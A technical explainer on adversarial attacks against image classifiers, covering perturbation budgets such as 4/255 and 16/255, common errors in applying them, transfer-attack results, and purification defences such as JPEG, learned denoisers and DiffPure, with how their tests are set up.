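Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly by their numbers. Croce and colleagues also rank CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and researchers who prove that no change within some distance can alter a classifier's answer often state that distance in ℓ2 as well. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, each value changes by 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change of size 0.5 is therefore guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 0.33/255, one-twelfth of the 4/255 budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same ℓ2 radius covers ℓ∞ attacks up to 2.3/255.

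The ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker use the whole 0.5 on a single colour value and change it by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so robustness in one norm does not imply robustness in the other.

Djilani and colleagues complain that older work on transfer attacks used large budgets. They list an ℓ2 budget of 15 in work on the theory of model complexity and 3 in work on non-robust features. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, these come to 9.9/255 and 2.0/255. The complaint fits the first much better than the second, although an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few places.

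### Visibility and attack strength

Changes of 4/255 are usually hard to see. At 16/255 they often show up as grain or blotches, especially in smooth areas such as sky. Visibility also depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues used five measures of image quality to compare attacks under the same ℓ∞ limit, and found that almost every transfer attack altered the image more noticeably than PGD did. They also found that each attack leaves a pattern distinct enough to identify the attack from the image. They add that a single norm is a poor guide to visibility unless perturbations are very small, which is a reason to prefer 4/255 for testing.

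An imperceptible change can also exceed the budget. Brightening a photograph by five levels exceeds 4/255 everywhere, and shifting it sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by more than 100 levels. A classifier that withstands every attack within 4/255 may still fail on either image. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small, bounded perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

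A figure for robust accuracy at 4/255 is also incomplete without the name of the attack, because attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in strength. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran ten steps of PGD at 4/255, with full access, against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. They fooled the ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images and the ConvNeXt-B on 14.2%. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same budget on RobustBench models with the same architectures and training sources, and it succeeded on 43.8% and 28.0% of images, respectively. Some of the difference comes from the attack, and the rest comes from the images, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only ones that every model in their comparison classified correctly, and these are probably easier.

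### Mistakes in applying the limit

**Normalisation.** Most ImageNet classifiers do not work directly on values from 0 to 1. Software first subtracts each colour channel's average over the training images and divides by the channel's standard deviation. For red, these numbers are 0.485 and 0.229. A common error is to apply the limit of 0.0157 after this step. The real change in a red value is then at most

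0.0157 × 0.229 = 0.0036,

or about 0.9/255. The attack runs at less than a quarter of the stated budget, which makes any defence look stronger than it is. The error is easy to miss, because an undefended classifier may fail at the smaller budget too.

On the normalised scale, the correct limit for red is 0.0157/0.229, or 0.0685, and the limits for green and blue are about 0.070. Treating normalisation as the first layer of the classifier is safer, because the attack then works on the original scale throughout.

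The clipping step has to use the right scale too. Normalised red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25. If an attacker clips them to the range from 0 to 1, every unnormalised red value below 0.485 rises to 0.485 and every one above 0.714 drops to 0.714. This badly distorts the image, and the classifier's resulting mistakes look like successful attacks. Some older classifiers use a scale from −1 to 1, on which one level is 2/255, so a limit of 4/255 allows a change of only two levels.

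An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an image file stores only whole levels. Saving the image therefore rounds each value by up to half a level, which is an eighth of a 4/255 budget. If the original values are whole levels, rounding can't push the example past the four-level limit, because the highest and lowest permitted values are also whole levels. Rounding can exceed the limit if the software resized the photograph and kept the fractions. For example, the attack may raise a value of 100.6 to 104.6, which rounds to 105, a change of 4.4 levels. Rounding the original before the attack prevents this.

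Zhao and colleagues note that taking the sign of the gradient helps keep an image on whole levels. This works if each step is a whole level, but not with PGD's random start or with steps of 1.6/255, a tenth of the 16/255 budget. Rounding affects very small budgets most. If an attacker changes whole-level values by at most 0.4/255, saving the file removes the whole perturbation. PNG preserves the rounded values, while JPEG alters them again.

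Test code typically shrinks an ImageNet photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224. Most researchers attack this crop, so the budget applies to the classifier's input. An attacker who alters the image before these steps loses part of the perturbation. Cropping a 256 by 256 image discards 23% of its pixels. Shrinking replaces neighbouring values with an average, so changes of +4, −4, +4 and −4 levels can cancel to zero, while four changes of +4 still average to +4. Plain averaging never makes a change larger than the budget, but bicubic resizing can slightly exceed it because it gives some neighbours negative weights.

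Resolution also affects the total change a budget allows. At 4/255, the largest possible ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is 6.09 for a 224 by 224 image and 8.12 for one of 299 by 299, the original size of the NIPS contest images. Croce and colleagues use one ℓ∞ budget for all ImageNet models, even though the models take images of different sizes.

### Where the usual budgets came from

Researchers who study transfer mostly adopted the images from the 2017 NIPS contest and its largest budget, 16/255. The large budget was practical because transfer attacks normally need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, as Zhao and colleagues point out. At a small budget, most methods score close to zero and are hard to tell apart.

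Research on defences settled on smaller budgets. Croce and colleagues set RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. They used the same two budgets to compare DiffPure with the models on RobustBench. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, they followed earlier work on purifiers and used 16/255. DiffPure results can therefore refer to budgets that differ by a factor of four.

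Croce and colleagues give only a general reason for their choices. They took thresholds already established in the literature, which researchers had chosen so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget. This criterion rules out budgets that would turn one object into another, but it can't single out 4/255, since people can still recognise most photographs at 8/255 and even 16/255. Djilani and colleagues call 4/255 a reasonable budget and cite RobustBench for it, so they add no independent argument.

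Training practice probably explains more. Croce and colleagues wanted to test models at the budgets developers had trained them for, and they fault an earlier benchmark for ignoring this and for using excessively large perturbations. Developers who want a place on the leaderboard now train at 4/255, which reinforces the choice. The budget also allowed useful comparisons at the time. Nie and colleagues list three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 27% and 38% at 4/255. A much larger budget would have pushed the accuracy of such models towards zero and left little to compare. So 4/255 is best understood as a convention that suited the models of its time, and nobody seems to have derived it from human vision or the abilities of real attackers.

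The convention is still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four classifiers trained and tested at 4/255, along with 17 others from RobustBench. Research on vision-language models, which connect images with text, often uses smaller budgets. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports results at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 for models trained at 1/255, and calls this established practice.

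### What white-box attacks achieve at 4/255

An undefended classifier has no useful resistance at this budget. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, it misclassified all 500 test images. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the network gave that label on 99.4% of images. Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one, so an attacker with that goal has budget to spare. The step of less than two levels that changed GoogLeNet's answer shows that smaller changes can be enough, although one image cannot establish a success rate.

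Adversarial training makes ImageNet classifiers much more robust at this budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The best of the 30 ImageNet entries, MeanSparse Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the attack succeeds on about 21% of the images that the model gets right. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features after training. Djilani and colleagues list an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse at 59.56% robust accuracy.

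The average entry is much weaker, with a clean accuracy of 73.12% and a robust accuracy of 46.69%. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the ImageNet entries score on average 8.5 percentage points lower on them than published models with ordinary training and the same or the closest architecture. This loss has shrunk as training has improved, and the average clean accuracy of new entries rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

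The newest RobustBench model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so 62.12% is the best result on the leaderboard but may not be the best anyone has achieved. DiffPure and most similar purifiers are not on the leaderboard because they use randomness.

### Transfer at 16/255 and at 4/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also measured how much transfer depends on the budget. They used 500 NIPS contest images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. They computed adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 and tried them on three undefended targets: the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives the average success rate on the three targets, with targeted attacks in the last column.

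| Attack | Main idea | Any error, 16/255 | Any error, 4/255 | Chosen error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Standard attack | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | Trained generator | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | Different loss | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | Flat regions of high loss | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | Adjusted surrogate | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | Different loss | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
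| OPS | Random transformations | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, every attack still fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on at least 94% of images, counting any misclassification as a success, so the drop does not mean that the attacks stopped working on the surrogate. BFA also falls from second place at 16/255 to fourth at 4/255, so a comparison at the larger budget is an unreliable guide to the smaller one. PGD at 4/255 fooled a target on an average of 14 images out of 500, and differences of one or two percentage points at this level could easily be due to chance.

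Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that success at 16/255 can be misleading. They say a large perturbation may damage the image's content so badly that many classifiers fail, even if they share no weakness. They therefore recommend 4/255 as the main test. As further evidence, they report that PGD examples computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255 fooled undefended classifiers on 78.5% of images. This change of surrogate made PGD, previously the weakest attack in the table, stronger than OPS.

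The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for the explanation is mixed. One would also expect a steep drop at 4/255 if the models do share a weakness. Suppose the target's prediction changes once its loss has risen by 2, and a shared direction raises the loss by 4 at 16/255. By the first-order formula, the same direction raises the loss by only 1 at 4/255, so the attack fails even though the models share the weakness.

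PGD's result counts against a simple version of the distortion account, in which large changes alone are enough to confuse these classifiers. Its perturbations had the same 16/255 limit as those of the other attacks, yet the three targets classified almost 94% of the images correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues could reply that the pattern of the changes matters, and that OPS and the other transfer attacks damage shapes and textures more than PGD does. Zhao and colleagues found that transfer attacks are more visible than PGD at the same budget, which supports this reply.

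The last column of the table is harder to explain by distortion. If damaged images produced wrong answers at random among ImageNet's other 999 classes, they would land on the chosen class about 0.1% of the time. OPS reached it on 11.7% of images, more than 100 times as often, so at least part of its success must come from directions that push different models towards the same class. The other attacks' results are ambiguous, since a low rate could reflect either distortion or the greater difficulty of causing a chosen error.

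The Swin-B result also fits both readings. Adversarially trained networks respond mainly to parts of the image that people would also consider important, so a strong attack on one may erase real content. But all classifiers could rely on those same features, in which case the attack exploits a shared weakness. A better test would add perturbations computed for one photograph to a different one. These would have the same size and texture but no connection to the new image, so any errors they caused would measure the effect of distortion alone. Asking people to label the altered images would also help.

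A small budget doesn't always prevent transfer. Djilani and colleagues used LGV to compute examples on a WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255, and these had a 90.1% success rate against an ordinary ResNet-50. Nearly all the other attacks they tried also exceeded 40% against that target, and although some could query it, most used only a surrogate. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the WideResNet-50-2 is a wider version of the ResNet-50, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose targets with very different designs.

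Attacks can transfer poorly between models that share an architecture but were trained differently. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested adversarial examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. PGD succeeded on 0.4% of images, and OPS, the best of the seven attacks, on 2.2%. When the examples were made on the adversarially trained model and tested on the ordinary one, PGD succeeded on 5.6%. At this budget, transfer rates can range from almost zero to 90%, depending on how closely the surrogate matches the target.

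## How purification changes an image before classification

A purifier is a function g that takes an image and returns a cleaned image of the same size. The defended pipeline passes the cleaned image to a classifier f, so it computes f(g(x)). The pipeline should give the correct label for a clean image x, and the same label when an attacker replaces x with an adversarial example x′. These aims conflict because the more g changes an image, the more likely it is to remove the perturbation, but also information the classifier needs.

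Adversarial training changes the weights of the classifier f but not the image. A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples and reject them instead of classifying them, whereas a pipeline with a purifier classifies every image.

Developers like purification because they can keep their existing classifier. Nie and colleagues put the same diffusion model in front of three different ImageNet classifiers without retraining any of them. Training a purifier only on clean images also requires no assumption about the attack, while adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier, adversarially trained on ℓ∞ changes, whose robust accuracy was 49.0% against AutoAttack at 8/255 but only 4.8% against StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly. Developers can also combine the two defences by putting a purifier in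 front of an adversarially trained classifier.

### Filters and JPEG compression

The simplest purifiers are fixed filters. An averaging filter replaces each colour value with the mean of its neighbourhood, and a median filter uses the median. Averaging, like shrinking an image, cancels opposite changes in neighbouring pixels. However, it also blurs edges and fine textures, and it doesn't remove perturbations that vary slowly across the image.

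JPEG compression removes information more selectively. The encoder converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered, each with a coefficient for its strength. Most of the loss occurs when the encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same entry to recover an approximate coefficient.

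Suppose the JPEG quantization table entry is 10 and the coefficient is 83. JPEG divides 83 by 10, rounds the result and stores 8, which the decoder multiplies by 10 to return 80. If an attack raises the coefficient to 84, the decoder still returns 80, so the change disappears. But if an attack raises a coefficient from 84 to 86, the output rises from 80 to 90, five times the original change.

The entries in the JPEG standard's example table for brightness run from 10 to 121. Changing each pixel by four levels with random signs typically changes a brightness coefficient by about 4 or less, which rounding often removes. An attacker who arranges the same four-level changes to match one wave pattern can change that pattern's coefficient by 26 to 32, enough to survive rounding with many of the table's entries. JPEG therefore removes random perturbations much better than ones designed to survive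 it.

JPEG also uses the same quantization table for every image, so it discards real detail along with noise. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, cite an earlier test in which JPEG compression lowered accuracy on clean images by 8%. Their own purifier replaces a few randomly chosen pixels with others from nearby, mostly in the background, where the changes should affect classification least. It then smooths the image by representing it as a sum of wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes and positions, and shrinking the weak ones while keeping the strong ones. Replacing 1% of the pixels, ten times as many as the purifier replaces, left the classification of clean images unchanged.

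### Learned denoisers

A neural network can learn what to remove from pairs of clean and attacked images. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of the same resolution so that fine detail is not lost. The network estimates the perturbation, which the purifier then subtracts. They first trained it to minimise the pixel error

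‖g(x′) − x‖₁,

the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the cleaned image and the original.

Liao and colleagues tested two denoisers, a U-net and an autoencoder, on adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone, an Inception-v3, at 4/255. The U-net reduced the average pixel error by about a fifth, but accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The autoencoder, which squeezes the whole image through a narrow middle layer, doubled the pixel error yet raised accuracy to 51.4%. It was no solution either, because its blurring lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%. The comparison shows that pixel error is a bad guide to whether an attack still works. Liao and colleagues attribute this to error amplification, in which the small part of the perturbation that the denoiser leaves behind grows from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changes the answer.

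Their remedy, the High-level Representation Guided Denoiser, keeps the U-net but measures the error inside the classifier:

‖f_l(g(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of layer l, either the last convolutional layer or the raw class scores. This loss ignores remaining pixel errors that have no effect on the classifier and penalises those that the network would amplify. Training needs no labels, because the target is the classifier's own response to the clean image. The finished denoiser can also protect classifiers other than the one that guided it.

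The denoiser built by Liao and colleagues depends on known attacks. They made 210,000 training examples from 30,000 photographs, using single-step and iterative sign attacks on three networks with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255. The denoiser won the 2017 NIPS contest, but adaptive attacks later broke it.

### Generative models

A generative model learns what natural images look like from clean images alone. A purifier can use such a model to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that fits what the model has learned. Researchers have tried several kinds of generative model for this.

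A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The purifier searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to the input and passes G(z) to the classifier. This removes anything the generator can't produce, which may include real detail as well as the perturbation. An autoregressive model predicts each colour value from those before it, so a purifier can replace improbable values with more probable ones nearby. An energy-based model assigns each image a number, its energy, which is low for natural images. The purifier changes the image in small steps that lower its energy and adds a little random noise at each step, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

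A purifier can reproduce its input faithfully and still fail to protect the classifier. Nie and colleagues passed photographs of faces through a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image and decodes it again, before a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Clean accuracy was 99.43%, but under an adaptive attack at 16/255 the pipeline misclassified every image. A purifier based on a GAN and a trained encoder had a lower clean accuracy, 93.95%, but withstood the same attack far better.

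### DiffPure

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise of any strength from images. To create a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes it gradually. DiffPure starts partway through this process, with the input image plus some noise. The parameter t* sets the noise level, between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise).

**Adding noise.** DiffPure scales down the input and adds noise in a single step:

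x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n.

Here n holds an independent random number for every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The function α falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases:

α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), with β(s) = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

**Removing noise.** The diffusion model then works back from t* to 0 in small steps of size Δ:

x ← x + ½β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] · Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · n.

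The network computes a score, s(x, t), which estimates the gradient of the log probability of noisy images at noise level t. The score points roughly from the noisy image towards the network's estimate of the clean one. Each step moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues used a step size of Δ = 0.001, so purifying an ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 takes 150 steps. The classifier then receives the purified image.

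The random numbers differ on every run, so the same input can produce different purified images and sometimes different labels. Nie and colleagues also tried a reverse process that adds no fresh noise. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, but the pipeline was much easier to attack.

### How much noise DiffPure adds

The usual constants are β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 20, for colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. At t* = 0.15 the integral is

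0.1 × 0.15 + 19.9 × 0.15² / 2 = 0.239,

so α is e^(−0.239), or 0.787, and

x(t*) = 0.887x′ + 0.461n.

The image has 0.887 of its original contrast, so the equivalent noise at full contrast has a standard deviation of 0.461/0.887, or 0.519. Halving this to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale gives 0.260, or about 66/255. The standard deviation of the noise on each colour value is therefore more than 16 times the size of a 4/255 perturbation.

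The same calculation for the other noise levels that Nie and colleagues used gives the following.

| Images | Attack budget | t* | Contrast kept | Noise, original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 97% | 33/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 95% | 43/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.15 | 89% | 66/255 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.5 | 28% | 435/255 |

ImageNet images get more noise than CIFAR-10 images, although the attack's ℓ∞ budget is half as large. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a large photograph repeat much of the same information, so the model can recover an object from noise that would hide it in a 32 by 32 image. For faces, the noise exceeds the whole range of colour values, yet the pipeline still detected eyeglasses in clean images with 93.77% accuracy. Smiles are subtler, and the accuracy of detecting them in clean images fell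 from 89.78% at t* = 0.4 to 87.62% at t* = 0.5.

Choosing t* is a compromise between removing the perturbation and keeping the object recognisable. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1. On ImageNet at t* = 0.15, it was 67.79% with a ResNet-50, which usually scores about 76% without a purifier. Robust accuracy first rose with t* and then fell, and the best value depended on the attack. DiffPure therefore still relies on some assumptions about the attack, because the developer has to choose a noise level that suits the expected perturbation, even though the diffusion model is never trained on adversarial examples.

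DiffPure is also slow. Purifying and classifying one ImageNet image took Nie and colleagues 17.14 seconds on an Nvidia V100 processor, 276 times as long as the classifier alone. They warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, which makes DiffPure unsuitable for defending against changes to an image's colours.

### What the theorems prove

Nie and colleagues justify the noise with a theorem about two collections of images. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising to level t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p_t‖q_t) measures how easily an observer could tell them apart, and is zero only if they are identical. The theorem says that it never increases as t grows:

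dD(p_t‖q_t)/dt = −½β(t) · E‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² ≤ 0,

where E is an average over noisy clean images. The right-hand side is a squared distance with a minus sign, so noise keeps drawing the distributions together until they coincide.

This holds for any attack, including one designed to defeat DiffPure, but it doesn't say how close the distributions are at the t* that DiffPure uses. For a single photograph the calculation is simple. Suppose an attacker uses the full 4/255 on every value of a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ2 distance of 6.09. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images form two clouds whose centres are 6.09 apart on the original scale. Noise spreads each cloud by 0.260 in every direction, including the direction of the perturbation. The centres are therefore about 23 standard deviations apart, and the divergence is

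½ × (6.09 / 0.260)² ≈ 275.

An observer who knew both images could tell which one the noisy version came from with almost no chance of error. The noise changes each colour value much more than the perturbation does, but its random signs mostly cancel along the perturbation's direction, as they did for the linear classifier. The centres would be within one standard deviation of each other only if t* were about 0.70 or higher, and at 0.70 only 8% of the image's contrast is left.

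DiffPure may still work, because the diffusion model has no access to the two images and may well remove the attacker's pattern as noise. That protection would come from how the network rebuilds the image, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Purification can also change an image's label even when the purified image looks natural. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data that form two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. A point from the first cluster can receive enough noise that the reverse process takes it to the second. Both clusters belong to the clean distribution, so a purifier can restore that distribution perfectly and still turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

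Nie and colleagues' other theorem does concern individual images. It assumes that the score's length is bounded, and states that with high probability

‖g(x′) − x‖₂ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖₂ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ,

where γ is half the integral of β up to t*, C₁ is at least √(2d) for an image with d colour values, and C₂ depends on the bound on the score. Both added terms grow with t*, which supports the advice not to use too much noise. As a guarantee it is very weak. At t* = 0.15 on a 224 by 224 image, the middle term alone is at least 142 on the scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every value by 94 levels. The bound also contains the full size of the perturbation and is smallest at t* = 0, when DiffPure does nothing, so it describes the harm that noise can do and gives no credit for removing the attack.

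### Newer purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, NADD, adds much more noise than DiffPure in fewer steps and is designed to keep the image from drifting into another class. Each reverse step combines the diffusion model's move with a pull towards a target near the input. The target's distance is chosen at random between a minimum and a maximum, within what they call a ring. The maximum keeps the result recognisable, and the minimum is meant to prevent the purifier from copying the perturbation back. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end of the reverse process, during which NADD also adds more noise. Nie and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler way to add randomness to DiffPure. They drew t* at random between 0.085 and 0.115 on CIFAR-10, which left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 88.86%.

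The pull keeps the purified image close to the input, but the input may itself be an adversarial example, so NADD's guarantee about distance doesn't ensure the right label either. NADD's practical advantage is speed. It uses a newer kind of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps, and takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an Nvidia H100. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same processor, which makes NADD just under four times as fast. The 47-fold improvement they advertise is over a purifier by Lee and Kim that runs a diffusion model eight times per image.

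**Learned compression.** In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) replaced JPEG with neural networks trained to compress images. Such networks usually learn to keep the file small and the reconstruction close to the original. Some are also trained for realism, meaning their outputs should be statistically hard to distinguish from natural images. A network trained this way might discard the exact texture of leaves on a tree and invent another that looks just as plausible. Räber and colleagues found that realism made the pipeline harder to attack. They suggest this is because the classifier receives images like those it was trained on, without JPEG's blocky artefacts, and because the invented detail can cover up what remains of the perturbation. The networks they tested make no random choices and need much less computation than diffusion models, so the researchers could run attacks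 on ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images.

**Optimisation at test time.** Other purifiers treat each input as a new optimisation problem. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They noticed that perturbations too small to see badly disrupt this reconstruction, because the network starts to rely on unrelated patches. Their purifier therefore changes the image to reduce the reconstruction error:

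x ← x − λ · sign(∇ₓL_rec(x)),

with a limit on the total change. This is PGD turned to defence, with sign steps that lower a loss which needs no label.

Dou and colleagues tested two reconstruction networks. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 88.57% with a masked autoencoder and 92.03% with MaskDiT, which is also a diffusion model. Further training of the purifier with the classification loss raised these to 90.09% and 93.11%. The original versions were slower than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, where a run with a batch size of 32 took 18.25 seconds with the masked autoencoder, 32.85 with MaskDiT and 12.39 with DiffPure. On ImageNet, the masked autoencoder took 31.51 seconds, MaskDiT 79.27 and DiffPure 81.54.

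Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, also optimise the image, but use a diffusion model at several noise levels at once. With a lot of noise, the model recovers the overall structure and is less affected by the attack, but loses detail. With little noise, it keeps the detail and possibly the perturbation. In its simplest form, TARO combines the two estimates into a target

u = u_coarse + γ · (u_fine − u_coarse),

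and moves the image towards it, repeating the process with new noise. Here γ is a setting that controls how much fine detail to restore, unrelated to the γ in DiffPure's theorem. If the coarse estimate of a colour value is 100 levels and the fine estimate is 110, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 115, beyond both.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean accuracy was 82.28% with TARO at γ = 0.5 and 93.09% at γ = 1.5, compared with 94.78% without a purifier. TARO also adds a delay, because every update runs the diffusion model once for each noise level. The best γ differed between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so the developer has to tune TARO for the likely perturbations, as with DiffPure's t*.

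## Testing a purifier with examples made without it

The quickest way to test a purifier is to compute adversarial examples on the classifier alone, purify them, and count how many the classifier then labels correctly. Papers often call this a transfer test, but it can differ from the transfer attacks on classifiers described earlier, where the attacker did not have the target's weights. In many tests of purifiers, the attacker has all the classifier's weights and lacks only the purifier.

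### Two questions about the attacker

Such tests differ in whether the attacker computed the examples on the classifier behind the purifier or on a different one, and in whether the attacker took the purifier into account. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations, which papers label inconsistently.

| | Attack ignores the purifier | Attack accounts for the purifier |
|---|---|---|
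| Same classifier as the target's | "Oblivious", "non-adaptive" or "grey-box", and sometimes "white-box" | "White-box" or "adaptive" |
| Different classifier | "Black-box" | No settled label |

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. The paper is about detectors, but the distinctions apply equally well to purifiers. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a defence. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of defence it is and how the developers trained it, but does not have the trained version. The left-hand column of the table covers zero-knowledge attacks, which are also called oblivious attacks.

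Liao and colleagues used "white-box" for attacks on their Inception-v3 that ignored the denoiser in front of it. They acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call these attacks oblivious. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) call the same situation grey-box in *PurSAMERE*. Their white-box attacker also has the purifier and the seeds of its random number generator, and can therefore predict the purifier's random choices.

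"Transfer" can also describe attacks in the right-hand column. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call their main attack on purifiers "transfer-only" because the attacker optimises examples through one purifier and then uses them against another. Both pipelines end in the same ResNet-50, so only the purifier changes.

The first question can matter a lot even when the attacker ignores the purifier. Liao and colleagues made two sets of adversarial examples from the same 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They made one set by attacking Inception-v3, the classifier they were defending, either alone or together with two other networks. They made the other by attacking Inception-v4, which they had kept out of the denoiser's training. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 with and without the version of their denoiser that they trained on the class scores.

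| Images | Without denoiser | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Attack included Inception-v3, 4/255 | 14.5% | 75.2% |
| Attack on Inception-v4, 4/255 | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Attack included Inception-v3, 16/255 | 14.4% | 69.2% |
| Attack on Inception-v4, 16/255 | 41.0% | 72.2% |

At 4/255, the accuracy with the denoiser is almost identical for the two sets, but the denoiser had far fewer errors to correct in the second. The examples from Inception-v4 lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by only 15.5 percentage points, compared with 62.2 for the others. If a paper reported only the 75.1%, readers couldn't tell that most of those images had never fooled the undefended classifier.

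The denoiser had another advantage on the first set, because its training examples included ones from the same two attacks.

### The protocol step by step

In a non-adaptive test, the attacker looks for the perturbation

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

and the tester then checks whether

f(g(x + δ*)) = y.

The purifier g appears only in the second line. The attack searches for a maximum using the classifier f alone, and in practice it finds an approximate one.

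A recent example is *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about removing the protective perturbations that people add to pictures to prevent AI editing. The paper also tests whether its purifier, EditorClean, works on perturbations aimed at classifiers, in what it calls a "non-adaptive transfer setting". EditorClean adds a little noise to the image and has an image-editing diffusion model reconstruct it.

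1. Draw 1,024 images at random from ImageNet's validation set and classify them with an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Run the standard version of AutoAttack on that ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. There is no purifier at this stage, so even Square, the attack that relies on queries, sends them to the bare classifier.
3. Classify the adversarial examples without purifying them, to confirm that the attack worked.
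4. Purify each example and classify the result with the same ResNet-50. DiffPure runs at its usual ImageNet noise level, t* = 0.15.
5. Purify and classify the unaltered images too, to measure the damage that the purifier does by itself.

The accuracies are below, with the numbers of images that they imply.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean images right | Attacked images right |
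|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 0.0% | 804 | 0 |
| DiffPure | 64.4% | 63.2% | 659 | 647 |
| EditorClean | 69.0% | 65.6% | 707 | 672 |

Both purifiers raise robust accuracy from zero to nearly two-thirds. Purifying clean images with DiffPure turns 145 correct answers into wrong ones, and the attack adds only 12 more errors. With EditorClean the figures are 97 and 35. EditorClean has the higher robust accuracy because it does less damage to clean images, even though the attack adds more errors than it does with DiffPure.

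Zhao, Zhai and colleagues say that EditorClean offers the best trade-off, which is fair if the totals are what matter. But the totals don't show that it is better at removing perturbations. The counts don't show that it is worse either, because both purifiers add random noise and a loss of 12 images in 1,024 could easily be due to chance.

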